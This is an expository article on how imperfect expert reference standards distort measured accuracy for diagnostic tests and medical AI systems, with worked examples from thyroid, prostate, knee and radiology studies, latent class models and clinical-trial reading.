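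With no events among 109 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. The selection criteria could also have hidden some recurrences. Patients qualified for the non-invasive group only if they had at least ten years of follow-up and no radioactive iodine, which would exclude someone whose tumour returned after three years and who then had iodine treatment or died. Many hidden recurrences are unlikely, though, because Nikiforov and colleagues found only 2 recurrences among 352 patients in earlier publications, and one of those 2 patients had an incompletely removed tumour. All 109 patients had an operation, so the study shows that removing the tumour was enough but did not test leaving it in place.

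Follow-up could not separate these tumours from benign nodules, since neither kind comes back, so the team used genetic mutations as the standard instead. Pathologists scored the nuclei from 0 to 3, and in 26 new cases a score of 2 or 3 identified mutated tumours with 98.6% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. A mutation shows that the growth is a true tumour but gives little indication of how dangerous it is. Of the non-invasive tumours that the team tested and kept in the study, 78% had a mutation, and none recurred.

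The World Health Organization adopted the new category in 2017 and now lists it among low-risk tumours. *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* (2026) reports that American guidelines endorse conservative management. After 2016, doctors found tiny tumour deposits in the lymph nodes of some patients whose tumours seemed to meet the criteria. In 2018, Nikiforov's group proposed excluding any tumour with well-formed papillae, the finger-like growths of classic papillary cancer (*Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary-Like Nuclear Features*).

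Long follow-up has shown how patients with NIFTP fare, but pathologists still have to recognise the tumour on each new slide, and they do not always agree. Hospitals in Asia report it less often than Western hospitals, which *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* (2025) attributes more to differences between pathologists than to ethnic differences between patients.

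### Prostate grades and deaths from prostate cancer

A prostate cancer grade predicts how the cancer will behave, so it can be tested against later deaths. Pathologists now condense Gleason scores into five grade groups, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) compared the grade groups in old pathology reports with an AI system's grading of the same men's slides.

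The researchers trained the system on pathologists' annotations to label small patches of tissue as pattern 3, 4, 5 or no tumour. The system then measured what percentage of each man's tumour each pattern occupied, across a median of about 30 slides per man. A statistical model fitted to deaths from prostate cancer turned these percentages into a risk score. All the men had had their prostates removed at one Austrian hospital, and 1,517 of them had a grade in their original report.

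The researchers evaluated both kinds of grading with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, in a pair of men, the grading gave the higher risk to the one known to have died of prostate cancer before the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The C-index was 0.79 for the pathologists' grades and 0.87 for the AI system's score, a difference of 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). The interval is wide because only 53 of the 1,517 men had died of the disease.

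Part of the difference came from the scale, since the risk score was continuous and a pathologist had five groups to choose from. When the researchers cut the score into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists', its performance fell to 0.85, and the lower end of the interval for the difference was 0.00. The researchers had also trained the model on deaths in the same group of patients, which gave it an advantage. They removed most of this advantage by leaving out each man when calculating his own score, but nobody adjusted the pathologists' grades to the local deaths.

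The disagreements are more informative than the averages. The pathologists had put 436 men in grade groups 3 to 5, and the AI system put 181 of them in its two lowest groups. None of the 181 died of prostate cancer. This is the comparison that Glasziou and colleagues recommend, and it favours the AI system, but it was not entirely fair. A high grade in the report could lead a doctor to recommend radiotherapy or hormones after surgery, and successful treatment would make the pathologist's high grade look mistaken. The AI system graded the slides years later, so its grades could not influence treatment. Wulczyn and colleagues checked for this by analysing the 1,327 men with no known further treatment, and the gap was the same size (0.85 against 0.77), though the hospital's records may not include treatment that men received elsewhere.

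The system learned its patterns from pathologists, but its grades predicted deaths better than the pathologists' reports did. A system that learns from readers can therefore do better than an ordinary reader. The system measures every patch on every slide by the same rule, whereas the reports came from 15 years of routine work, during which the grading rules changed. The study did not include specialists in prostate pathology, who might have narrowed the gap.

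Later work extended the method to biopsies. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, ran a newer system on Swedish biopsy slides from 1998 to 2015 and, for 965 men, compared its grades with deaths from prostate cancer. Men it put in grade group 5 died of the disease at roughly five to seven times the rate of men in group 1, depending on the exact Gleason score. The system called the biopsies of 58 men benign, but all 58 had prostate cancer and 18 died of it. Their death rate was similar to that of group 1. The study had no comparable grade from a pathologist for each man, so it cannot show whether the system predicted deaths better than pathologists would have.

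Other researchers train models on outcomes instead of grades. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict when a man's PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood, would rise again after surgery. They tested the models on four groups of patients in Europe and the Americas. In three of the four groups, their best model alone was less accurate than CAPRA-S, an established score that combines clinical and pathological findings. Adding the model to CAPRA-S raised the C-index from 0.725–0.772 to 0.749–0.788. The gain was modest, and they measured it on the same patients they had used to fit the combination.

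The definition of recurrence also varied between hospitals. Three of the groups required two consecutive PSA readings of at least 0.2 ng/mL, and the fourth required a single reading of at least 0.1 ng/mL, so the same man could have a recurrence in Cologne but not in Nijmegen. Definitions of death and metastasis vary less, but these outcomes take longer to occur. In *Rethinking Gleason pattern quantification in predicting metastasis*, Kroon, Remmers and colleagues (2025) related the amount of each Gleason pattern to the spread of the cancer in 1,881 Dutch men whose cancers were found by screening between 1993 and 2007.

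### Knee X-rays and pain

Outcomes can also show that a grading scale misses something, even when readers apply it consistently. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Doctors have often attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

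Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021, summarised in a National Academies presentation) trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. They used radiologists' measurements only as secondary training targets. The data came from 4,172 Americans with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it, and the team held out 1,295 of them to test the model. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain.

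Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Among knees with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap. Among knees with the same model score, the difference was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43%. The team concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from something visible in the knee that the standard grade did not capture.

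That conclusion holds only if the model found a feature of the knee rather than a stand-in for the patient's race or circumstances. Its score still predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within each racial group, which the model could not have achieved by recognising race alone. The score also kept its advantage when the team reduced it to five levels, like the radiologists' scale. Models trained without Black patients reduced the gap by about half as much as models trained on equally large, mixed groups. But the team could not identify the features that the model used, so radiologists cannot yet check them.

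Pain is also a noisy standard. The model explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees and the radiologists' grade explained 10%, so both left most of it unexplained. The radiologists were asked to grade damage, not predict pain, so their lower figure does not mean they misread the films. Surgeons consider the grade when they decide whom to offer a new knee. In a simulation, using the model's score instead doubled the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%. The study could not test whether those patients would have benefited.

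### Early cancer without a gold standard

Most AI systems that look for cancer learn from pathologists' labels, without any follow-up of the patients. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argued that this makes overdiagnosis part of the training. Doctors and patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death, but a pathologist sees the tissue at only one moment, and colleagues may disagree about whether a small early lesion is cancer at all. A system trained on those labels will be more consistent than people, but it has no information about which lesions would have done harm. It will also be fast and cheap, so Adamson and Welch expected doctors to order more biopsies and find more harmless cancers.

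Their remedy was to have a diverse panel of pathologists label every training case, and to train the system to recognise three categories: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disagreement. The disagreement category would flag slides for more expert attention and might justify gentler treatment. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they added that patients with early cancer should be more optimistic about their prognosis if pathologists had disagreed about the diagnosis.

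The thyroid study gives this idea partial support. Pathologists had long disagreed about the non-invasive tumours, and those patients did well. But when Nikiforov and colleagues re-examined the 30 candidates on which the 24 pathologists had differed most, they removed 28 from the non-invasive group. Half of the 28 lacked the nuclear features of cancer, and the other half had invasion or growth patterns that pointed to a more serious cancer than their label indicated. Pathologists can therefore disagree about dangerous tumours as well as harmless ones.

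The same worry applies to the German melanoma collection. Up to 22 of its invasive melanomas thicker than 1 mm could have ended up in the middle category because the eight experts were not unanimous on them. The number could be lower, since some experts may have disagreed only about whether a melanoma was invasive. Gentler treatment would be a mistake for many of these patients.

The size of the middle category also depends on the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently recognises an obvious cancer 98% of the time, a panel of three will be unanimous on 94% of obvious cancers, a panel of eight on 85% and a panel of 24 on 62%. Recording the share of pathologists who call a case cancer would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the share at which treatment changes. Adamson and Welch acknowledged that three categories might be too few for Gleason scoring, according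 to Health Imaging's *Machine learning's success may depend on addressing 'gray areas' of cancer diagnosis*.

A more basic problem is that pathologists can unanimously diagnose a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The case would be labelled "cancer", and a system trained on the three labels would learn to label similar cases the same way. Only follow-up of untreated patients could identify these tumours, and few patients are likely to go untreated after a unanimous diagnosis of cancer.

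## What an imperfect reference does to a measured score

Deaths and recurrences take years to accumulate, so most studies score a test or an AI system against readers' opinions instead. Some of those opinions are wrong, so a correct answer can be scored as a mistake, or a mistake as correct. We can calculate how much this changes the score with simple arithmetic.

### Independent errors

Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 patients (10%) have a disease, and that a test for it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. The investigators do not know who has the disease, so they use one reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% as the reference standard. Assume also that the test and the reader make their mistakes independently. The test is then equally likely to miss a diseased patient whether or not the reader found the disease, and equally likely to flag a healthy patient whether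 or not the reader did.

| | Patients | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, reader says positive | 1,600 | 1,520 | 80 |
| Healthy, reader says positive | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| All whom the reader calls positive | 2,500 | 1,565 | 935 |
| Diseased, reader says negative | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Healthy, reader says negative | 17,100 | 855 | 16,245 |
| All whom the reader calls negative | 17,500 | 1,235 | 16,265 |

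The investigators see only the two rows of totals, from which they calculate a sensitivity of 1,565 / 2,500 = 62.6% and a specificity of 16,265 / 17,500 = 92.9%. Only 80 of the 935 apparent misses are real. In the other 855, the test gave a correct negative result for a healthy patient whom the reader had called diseased.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the general formulas. Let p be the share of patients with the disease, s and t the sensitivity and specificity of the test, and S and T those of the reference:

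apparent sensitivity = [p × S × s + (1 − p) × (1 − T) × (1 − t)] / [p × S + (1 − p) × (1 − T)]

apparent specificity = [p × (1 − S) × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × T × t] / [p × (1 − S) + (1 − p) × T]

Even a perfect test would have an apparent sensitivity of only 64% when scored against this reader, because it would agree with the reader's 1,600 true positives but call the 900 false positives negative.

A majority vote of three such readers makes a better reference. If they err independently, all three find a given case of disease with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two find it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority's sensitivity is 89.6%. The same calculation gives a specificity of 99.3%, which reduces the false alarms from 900 to about 130. The next table shows how the 95% test appears to perform.

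| Patients with the disease | Sensitivity against one reader | Specificity against one reader | Sensitivity against majority of three | Specificity against majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 94.8% | 55.0% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 89.7% | 79.3% | 94.3% | 86.5% |

When the disease is rare, most of the reader's positive calls are false alarms, and apparent sensitivity falls sharply. When it is common, the reader's misses make up a large part of the negative group, and apparent specificity falls. At a prevalence of 10%, using the majority reading of five readers as the reference would bring apparent sensitivity to 94.0%, close to the true value. But this holds only if the readers err independently, and the readers of the fatty tumour scans clearly did not.

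### Correcting the score

Investigators who know the reference's sensitivity and specificity can use the formulas in reverse to correct the test's apparent scores. In Sherwin's invented study, the reference classifies 50 patients as diseased and 60 as healthy, and the test agrees on 38 of the 50 and 48 of the 60. The test's apparent sensitivity is 76% and its apparent specificity is 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected sensitivity is 91% and its corrected specificity is 86%.

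The correction depends on the accuracy of the figures used in it. Sherwin repeats the calculation with a reference whose sensitivity is 75% and specificity 90%, and gives the corrected values as 85% and 100%. But the formula gives a specificity of 101.5%, which is impossible. With real data, such a result would mean that the assumed figures were wrong, that the errors were not independent, or that chance had distorted a small sample. If a wrong assumption produced a possible value, such as 97%, the result would not reveal the error.

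Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume independent errors when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms, such as a blood test and a scan. An AI system and a radiologist reading the same film do not meet that condition. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found in simulations that every correction method it examined performed poorly when the errors were related.

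### Shared errors

In the earlier example of 20,000 patients and a single reader, the test misses 100 patients and raises 900 false alarms, whatever the reader does. The number of patients that both the test and the reader get wrong can vary.

| | Independent errors | Half of the test's errors shared | All of the test's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test's misses that the reader also missed | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
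| Test's false alarms that the reader also raised | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 62.6% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Apparent specificity | 92.9% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| True sensitivity and specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Shared errors raise the score because the investigators count a shared mistake as a correct answer, but they do not always raise it above the true value, as the middle column shows for sensitivity. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that the bias can be upward or downward, depending on prevalence, the accuracy of the test and how strongly the errors are related. In their example, the test and the reference both have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. If 60% of the test's mistakes coincide with the reference's, rather than the 20% expected by chance, apparent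 sensitivity is 65% when 5% of patients have the disease and 89% when 90% do.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* considers a reference that finds only half of the cases but has no false positives. Measured against it, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% scores 80% if the two make errors independently. If their errors in diseased patients have a correlation of 0.4, the test scores 96%. The score rises because the reference also misses most of the cases the test misses, so those cases are left out of the count.

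A system that copies the reference scores higher than a perfect test, because shared mistakes count as correct. Measured against the single reader, a perfect test has an apparent sensitivity of 64%. A system that reproduced all of the reader's answers would score 100%, although it would miss a fifth of the cases of disease.

The same thing happens to human readers. If a panel's majority is wrong on 10 of 100 slides, a pathologist who diagnoses all 100 correctly scores 90% against the panel. Another, who makes the panel's ten mistakes and five more, scores 95% despite being right on only 85 slides. Some investigators also drop or discount readers who differ from the rest. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) points out that if only one reader is accurate, this procedure removes that reader as an outlier.

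AI systems are especially exposed to this problem because they learn from readers' labels. Careless slips in the training labels are mostly random and tend to average out, but a system can learn a consistent habit, such as calling faint changes normal. If readers with the same habit then label the test cases, the system's matching errors count as correct. A system does not necessarily copy every error, as the prostate grading system showed, but Wulczyn's team could find that out only because it had records of the men's deaths.

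Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, looked for this effect in knee X-rays. They asked 51 secondary school students to mark 50 knees for osteoarthritis, with and without help from an AI system trained on labels from the public repository that supplied the X-rays. If the system and the repository had both missed the disease, a student who accepted the system's answer was marked right and a student who saw the disease was marked wrong. A radiologist and two residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the labels. Of the 25 knees labeled normal in the repository, they called five diseased and 14 doubtful. Of the 25 labeled diseased, they called nine doubtful and none normal.

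With the system's help, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the repository. When scored against the new panel, on the 27 knees the panel did not call doubtful, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. This is only limited evidence that the first gain was an artefact of the reference, because the odds ratios for the benefit were similar (1.23 and 1.16) and the second analysis had only about half as many films. The panel was not a firm standard either, since its three members had a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale before they met.

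### Scoring readers against one another

Investigators who compare an AI system with human readers often use the same people to set the reference and to supply the human scores. The result then depends on whose votes set the reference. Suppose three readers and an AI system each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, their errors are independent, and the prevalence is 10%.

| Scoring method | Reader's apparent sensitivity | AI system's apparent sensitivity |
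|---|---|---|
| Both against the majority of all three readers | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| Reader against each colleague in turn, AI system against the majority of all three | 53.0% | 74.9% |
| Both against the other two readers, counting only cases on which those two agree | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Scoring everyone against the majority vote of all the readers favours the readers, because each reader's own vote helps decide the reference. Comparing each reader with single colleagues, and the AI system with the majority, favours the AI system by 22 points, because the majority is a much more accurate reference than a single colleague. An AI system that agrees with the consensus better than radiologists agree with one another may therefore be no better than a radiologist.

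*From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI system that sorts alerts from patients' home monitoring devices, deals with this by leaving out one clinician at a time and scoring both that clinician and the AI system against the same two remaining colleagues. When two colleagues disagree there is no majority, and *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* excludes those cases. In the example above, that would drop 12% of all patients and 32% of those with the disease. Real readers disagree mostly about difficult cases, so the comparison is fair, but the cases left in it are easier.

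Leaving a reader out can also change the voting rule. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven specialists read 604 recordings of brain waves for prolonged seizure activity. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI system under test. A recording counted as positive if more than half of the specialists called it positive, and eight recordings met that rule. Reviewer 1 had found six of the eight, or 75%. Without reviewer 1's vote, only five recordings were still positive, and reviewer 1 had found three of those, or 60%. The three lost recordings had depended on reviewer 1's vote and now counted as reviewer 1's false alarms.

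Leaving each of the seven reviewers out of the reference group in turn lowered the reviewers' median sensitivity from 75% to 60%. The AI system's sensitivity was 87.5% against the whole group, and its median was 100% against the reduced groups. It also raised more false alarms than the reviewers, with a specificity of 93.5% compared with their 98.7%. Each comparison included only three to eight positive recordings, so a single recording could change a sensitivity by 12 to 33 points.

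Researchers who want to replace human labellers with language models have built a formal test on the same principle, which checks whether the model represents the group as well as the person left out does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three people, because with two the test only shows which of them the model resembles more. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), is less sensitive to errors that the labellers share, but acknowledges that such errors limit every test that relies on human labels. Leaving a reader out prevents readers from being scored against a reference that includes their own vote, but it does not correct for mistakes that the remaining readers share with the AI system.

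### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each reader's error rates when nobody knows the true diagnoses. The method starts with a guess at the diagnoses and uses it to estimate how often each reader makes mistakes. It then uses those error rates to weigh the readers' answers and work out the probable diagnoses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

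Suppose that readers A, B and C each call 20 slides cancer or benign.

| Readers' answers | Slides | Majority | Chance of cancer after one round | Chance of cancer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three say cancer | 4 | Cancer | 99% | Over 99% |
| A and B say cancer, C benign | 3 | Cancer | 97% | 99% |
| C and one of A and B say cancer | 2 | Cancer | 71% | 81% |
| Only A or only B says cancer | 2 | Benign | 31% | 60% |
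| Only C says cancer | 3 | Benign | 3% | 5% |
| All three say benign | 6 | Benign | 1% | 2% |

The first estimate is the majority vote, which labels nine slides cancer and 11 benign. Measured against it, A identified eight of the nine cancers (89%) and 10 of the 11 benign slides (91%). B did equally well. C identified six of the nine cancers (67%) and eight of the 11 benign slides (73%).

A slide that only A called cancer could be a cancer that B and C missed or a benign slide that A misread. The first has a probability of 0.45 × 0.89 × 0.11 × 0.33 = 0.015, where 0.45 is the share of slides that are cancer by the opening guess. The second has a probability of 0.55 × 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.73 = 0.033. The chance of cancer is therefore 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.033), or about 31%.

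In the next round, this slide counts as 0.31 of a cancer and 0.69 of a benign slide, and every other slide is split in the same way. Recounting the mistakes with these fractions lowers C's estimated sensitivity from 67% to 61%. The new error rates give each slide a new chance of cancer, and the steps repeat. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure", and it needs many rounds on these 20 slides.

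The final estimates give A and B a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%, give C 57% and 67%, and put the share of slides that are cancer at half. The two slides that only A or only B called cancer now each have a 60% chance of being cancer, although the majority called them benign. A and B each miss about one cancer in six but rarely call a benign slide cancer, so a positive call from one outweighs a negative call from the other, and C's call changes the probability only a little.

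With so few slides, a single reading can change the result a lot. If C had called one more slide in the second row cancer, the chance for the two disputed slides would be 24% instead of 60%. In Dawid and Skene's own example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant estimating 60 separate error rates.

Walter and Irwig applied the same model to chest films of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three experienced readers had checked for thickening of the lining of the lung. Judged by the majority vote, the readers missed 14%, 25% and 16% of cases. The model's estimates were higher, at 24%, 36% and 25%, because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority, which hides some of that reader's misses. But the standard errors were 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition and so there were few cases.

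The method needs at least three readers. Two readers produce four combinations of answers, which give three independent numbers, too few to estimate the five unknowns (two error rates for each reader and the prevalence). Three readers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the model can reproduce the 20 slides above exactly. Because of that exact fit, the data can't be used to check whether the model is right unless a fourth reader is added.

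### Latent class models and their limits

Dawid and Skene's method is a latent class model. These models assume that patients fall into hidden groups, usually two, that explain the pattern of readers' answers. The simplest version also assumes that readers err independently within each group. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) works out the estimates for three tests directly and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when this independence assumption fails.

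The assumption of independence fails whenever some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 cancers are obvious and every reader finds them, while the other 50 are subtle and any given reader finds each one half of the time. A reader's true sensitivity is then 75%. Two readers both find 62.5 cancers on average, so when one reader finds a cancer, the other also finds it 83% of the time. An investigator who assumes independence will take 83% as the sensitivity and conclude that there are 90 cancers instead of 100. Yerushalmy made an early attempt to allow for this by putting unmissable lesions in a separate group.

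Spencer (2012), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers*, generalised John Uebersax's 1988 result. Uebersax showed that a simple latent class model never overstates a reader's error rates if the model rates the reader as better than chance and if the readers' answers depend on the patient's true condition only through the patient's hidden group, or latent class.

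This happens because the model's hidden group doesn't exactly match the disease. Suppose the model estimates that a reader calls 5% of the healthy group and 90% of the diseased group positive. If the model's diseased group includes 10% of the people who are really healthy, the reader's true false-positive rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. Any weighted average of 5% and 90% is at least 5%, so the model's figure can only be too low.

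Spencer extended the result to models in which cases differ in difficulty or in measured characteristics, such as age. In these models the guarantee holds only under further conditions, and if they fail, the model can understate readers' accuracy. Spencer's longer working paper, *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008), checks the theory against data with known answers, including a set of 666 people who had three hearing tests and a definitive examination.

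| Hearing test | False-positive rate, model | False-positive rate, actual | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

Another data set shows where such errors come from. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and compared the answers with the university's records. For one wording, the model estimated that 2% of those with such a grade had denied it, but the records showed that 26% had. People who forget or hide a bad grade tend to do so however the question is worded, and the model can't distinguish a consistent denial from a true answer. The same problem arises when readers tend to miss the same findings.

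Shared errors can also make the wrong reader look inaccurate. In the asbestos study, readers 1 and 3 had similar estimated error rates, and reader 2 had higher ones. Walter and Irwig say that reader 2 may have been less accurate, but that the same figures could arise if readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes.

Statisticians have proposed models that allow for related errors, but Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, warn that choosing among them is difficult in practice. Tests of model fit offer limited help because, as Walter and Irwig note, they may have little power to detect related errors. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues report similar problems in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses human labels to calculate a lower limit for a system's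 accuracy instead of a single estimate. This limit also depends on assumptions, which the paper's experiments could check only on tasks where the true answers were known.

### Labels close to a coin toss

All of these methods assume that each case has one right answer. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider cases where readers are so divided that the majority answer means little. If experts split almost evenly on every case, another expert will match the majority label only about half the time, so a benchmark made of such cases cannot distinguish an expert from someone guessing at random.

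Disagreement among experts can greatly lower a measured score even when they are not evenly split. If each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the majority label, a new expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If each has a 90% chance of choosing it, the new expert's chance of scoring that high is 99%. A low score for human readers may therefore reflect uncertainty in the labels more than the readers' ability.

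Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They compared three other radiologists with several AI models, including Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced. The table gives the share of X-rays on which each radiologist or model matched the majority of the five.

| Finding | Vote among the five radiologists | Films | Three other radiologists (average) | Gemini 3 |
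|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other medical devices | 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| | 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| | 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Enlarged heart | 5 to 0 | 162 | 98% | 91% |
| | 4 to 1 | 196 | 79% | 72% |
| | 3 to 2 | 142 | 66% | 63% |

The radiologists led Gemini 3 by 26 points on medical devices where the panel was unanimous, and by five points where it split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when overall scores fall below 80%. This is sound advice, but the score within a group can mislead. Only six of the 162 films with a unanimous verdict on heart size showed an enlarged heart, so a system that always answered "normal" would have scored 96% on that group, higher than Gemini 3.

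Their second data set, of about 200,000 German mammograms, cannot support the comparison in the same way because it had no independent reader. Instead, they drew the "human" answer at random from the readings that had produced the label, so where the two doctors had agreed, this simulated reader always matched the label.

Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often an AI system would agree with the next qualified reader, rather than how accurate it is. On 1,144 cell nuclei from five breast cancer slides, the system matched the five pathologists' answers 55% of the time, whether or not the pathologists had seen suggestions from other software. However, about a fifth of individual answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the system. The estimated agreement with a future reader ranged from about 41% to 65%,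 depending on assumptions about how readers vary and how their errors relate to the system's.

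## Expert readings in clinical trials

Drug trials depend on expert readings at two points. Before treatment, a pathologist or radiologist decides whether a patient has the disease at the stage the trial is meant to study. This reading may be a HER2 score, which pathologists struggle to reproduce at the low end of the scale. After treatment, a reader decides whether the patient has improved or worsened, and the investigators compare the treated group with a control group. Random errors at either point make an effective drug look weaker than it is.

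### How many more patients

Suppose that 40% of patients respond to a drug and 20% respond to a placebo, and that the reader who judges response has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Of 100 treated patients, the reader recognises 32 of the 40 who responded and wrongly counts 12 of the 60 who did not, which gives an apparent response rate of 44%. Of 100 patients on placebo, the reader counts 16 true responders and 16 false ones, which gives a rate of 32%. The measured difference is therefore 12 percentage points, while the true difference is 20.

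In general, the apparent difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.6. The number of patients needed in each group is proportional to

[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the response rates in the two groups. With perfect reading, this is 0.40 / 0.04 = 10. With the 80% reader, it is 0.464 / 0.0144 = 32.2, so the trial needs about 3.2 times as many patients.

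Errors in admitting patients also increase the number a trial needs. Suppose a quarter of the patients were admitted by mistake and respond 20% of the time whether or not they get the drug. The true response rate in the treated group is then only 35%. The last row of the table gives the numbers of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level.

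| | Perfect reading | Response misread | Response misread and a quarter wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent response, drug | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Apparent response, placebo | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| Apparent difference | 20 points | 12 points | 9 points |
| Patients needed per group | 79 | 253 | 446 |

A sponsor who ignored these errors would run a trial that is too small. With 106 patients per group, the trial would have a 90% chance of success if the readings were perfect, but a 44% chance if the reader misjudged response as described above. In *Liver Biopsy Reads*, a presentation on liver trials, the statistician Shah argues that sensitivity is a better measure of reading quality than kappa.

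### Random error and bias

Random misreading makes real effects harder to detect, but it does not make false positives more likely. If the drug does nothing and 20% of patients respond in both groups, a reader who classifies 80% of responders and 80% of non-responders correctly will report a 32% response rate in both.

Reader bias can make an ineffective drug appear to work. In many cancer trials the doctors know who is getting the new drug, because it has obvious side effects or because the control group gets a different kind of treatment. Suppose again that the drug does nothing, but the reader is more inclined to call doubtful cases responses in treated patients, so that specificity is 70% for them and 80% for the control group. The apparent response rates are 40% and 32%. Because enrolling more patients makes up for random error but not for bias, a trial with 253 patients per group would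 have a 47% chance of finding a significant benefit, and one with 1,000 per group would have a 96% chance.

Better readers, or more of them, reduce random error, but reducing bias requires readers who don't know which treatment the patient received.

### Measuring tumours

Most trials in solid tumours judge response by RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours), a set of rules from 2000, revised in 2009. At the first scan, the reader chooses up to five "target" tumours, no more than two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. A fall of at least 30% in this sum is a partial response. A rise of at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest sum so far is progression. A new tumour or unmistakable growth in the non-target tumours also counts as progression. Trials often use these rules to calculate progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient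 dies.

Two radiologists can measure everything correctly and still reach different results. Suppose a patient has three liver tumours with diameters of 60, 40 and 38 mm, and treatment shrinks them to 42, 26 and 30 mm. One radiologist picks the two largest. Their combined diameter falls by 32%, from 100 to 68 mm, which is a partial response. The other radiologist finds the edge of the 40 mm tumour too blurred to measure reliably and picks the 60 and 38 mm tumours. Their combined diameter falls by 27%, from 98 to 72 mm, which is not a response. *Evaluation bias in objective response rate and disease control rate* lists the choice of target tumours as one source of subjectivity, along with varying measurements, missed new tumours and different judgements of unmeasured tumours.

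To guard against bias, sponsors often pay for blinded independent central review, in which independent experts read the scans without knowing which treatment each patient received (Cytel, *Blinded Independent Central Review in Oncology Trials*, 2025). Usually, two radiologists read every patient's scans separately. If they disagree about the response or the date of progression, a third radiologist, the adjudicator, decides which reading stands.

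Adjudication is common, partly because each patient has many scans. If two radiologists agreed on 95% of scans, and their disagreements were independent from scan to scan, they would disagree at least once over six scans in 26% of patients. The adjudicator sees only the disputed cases, so cannot catch a mistake that both radiologists make.

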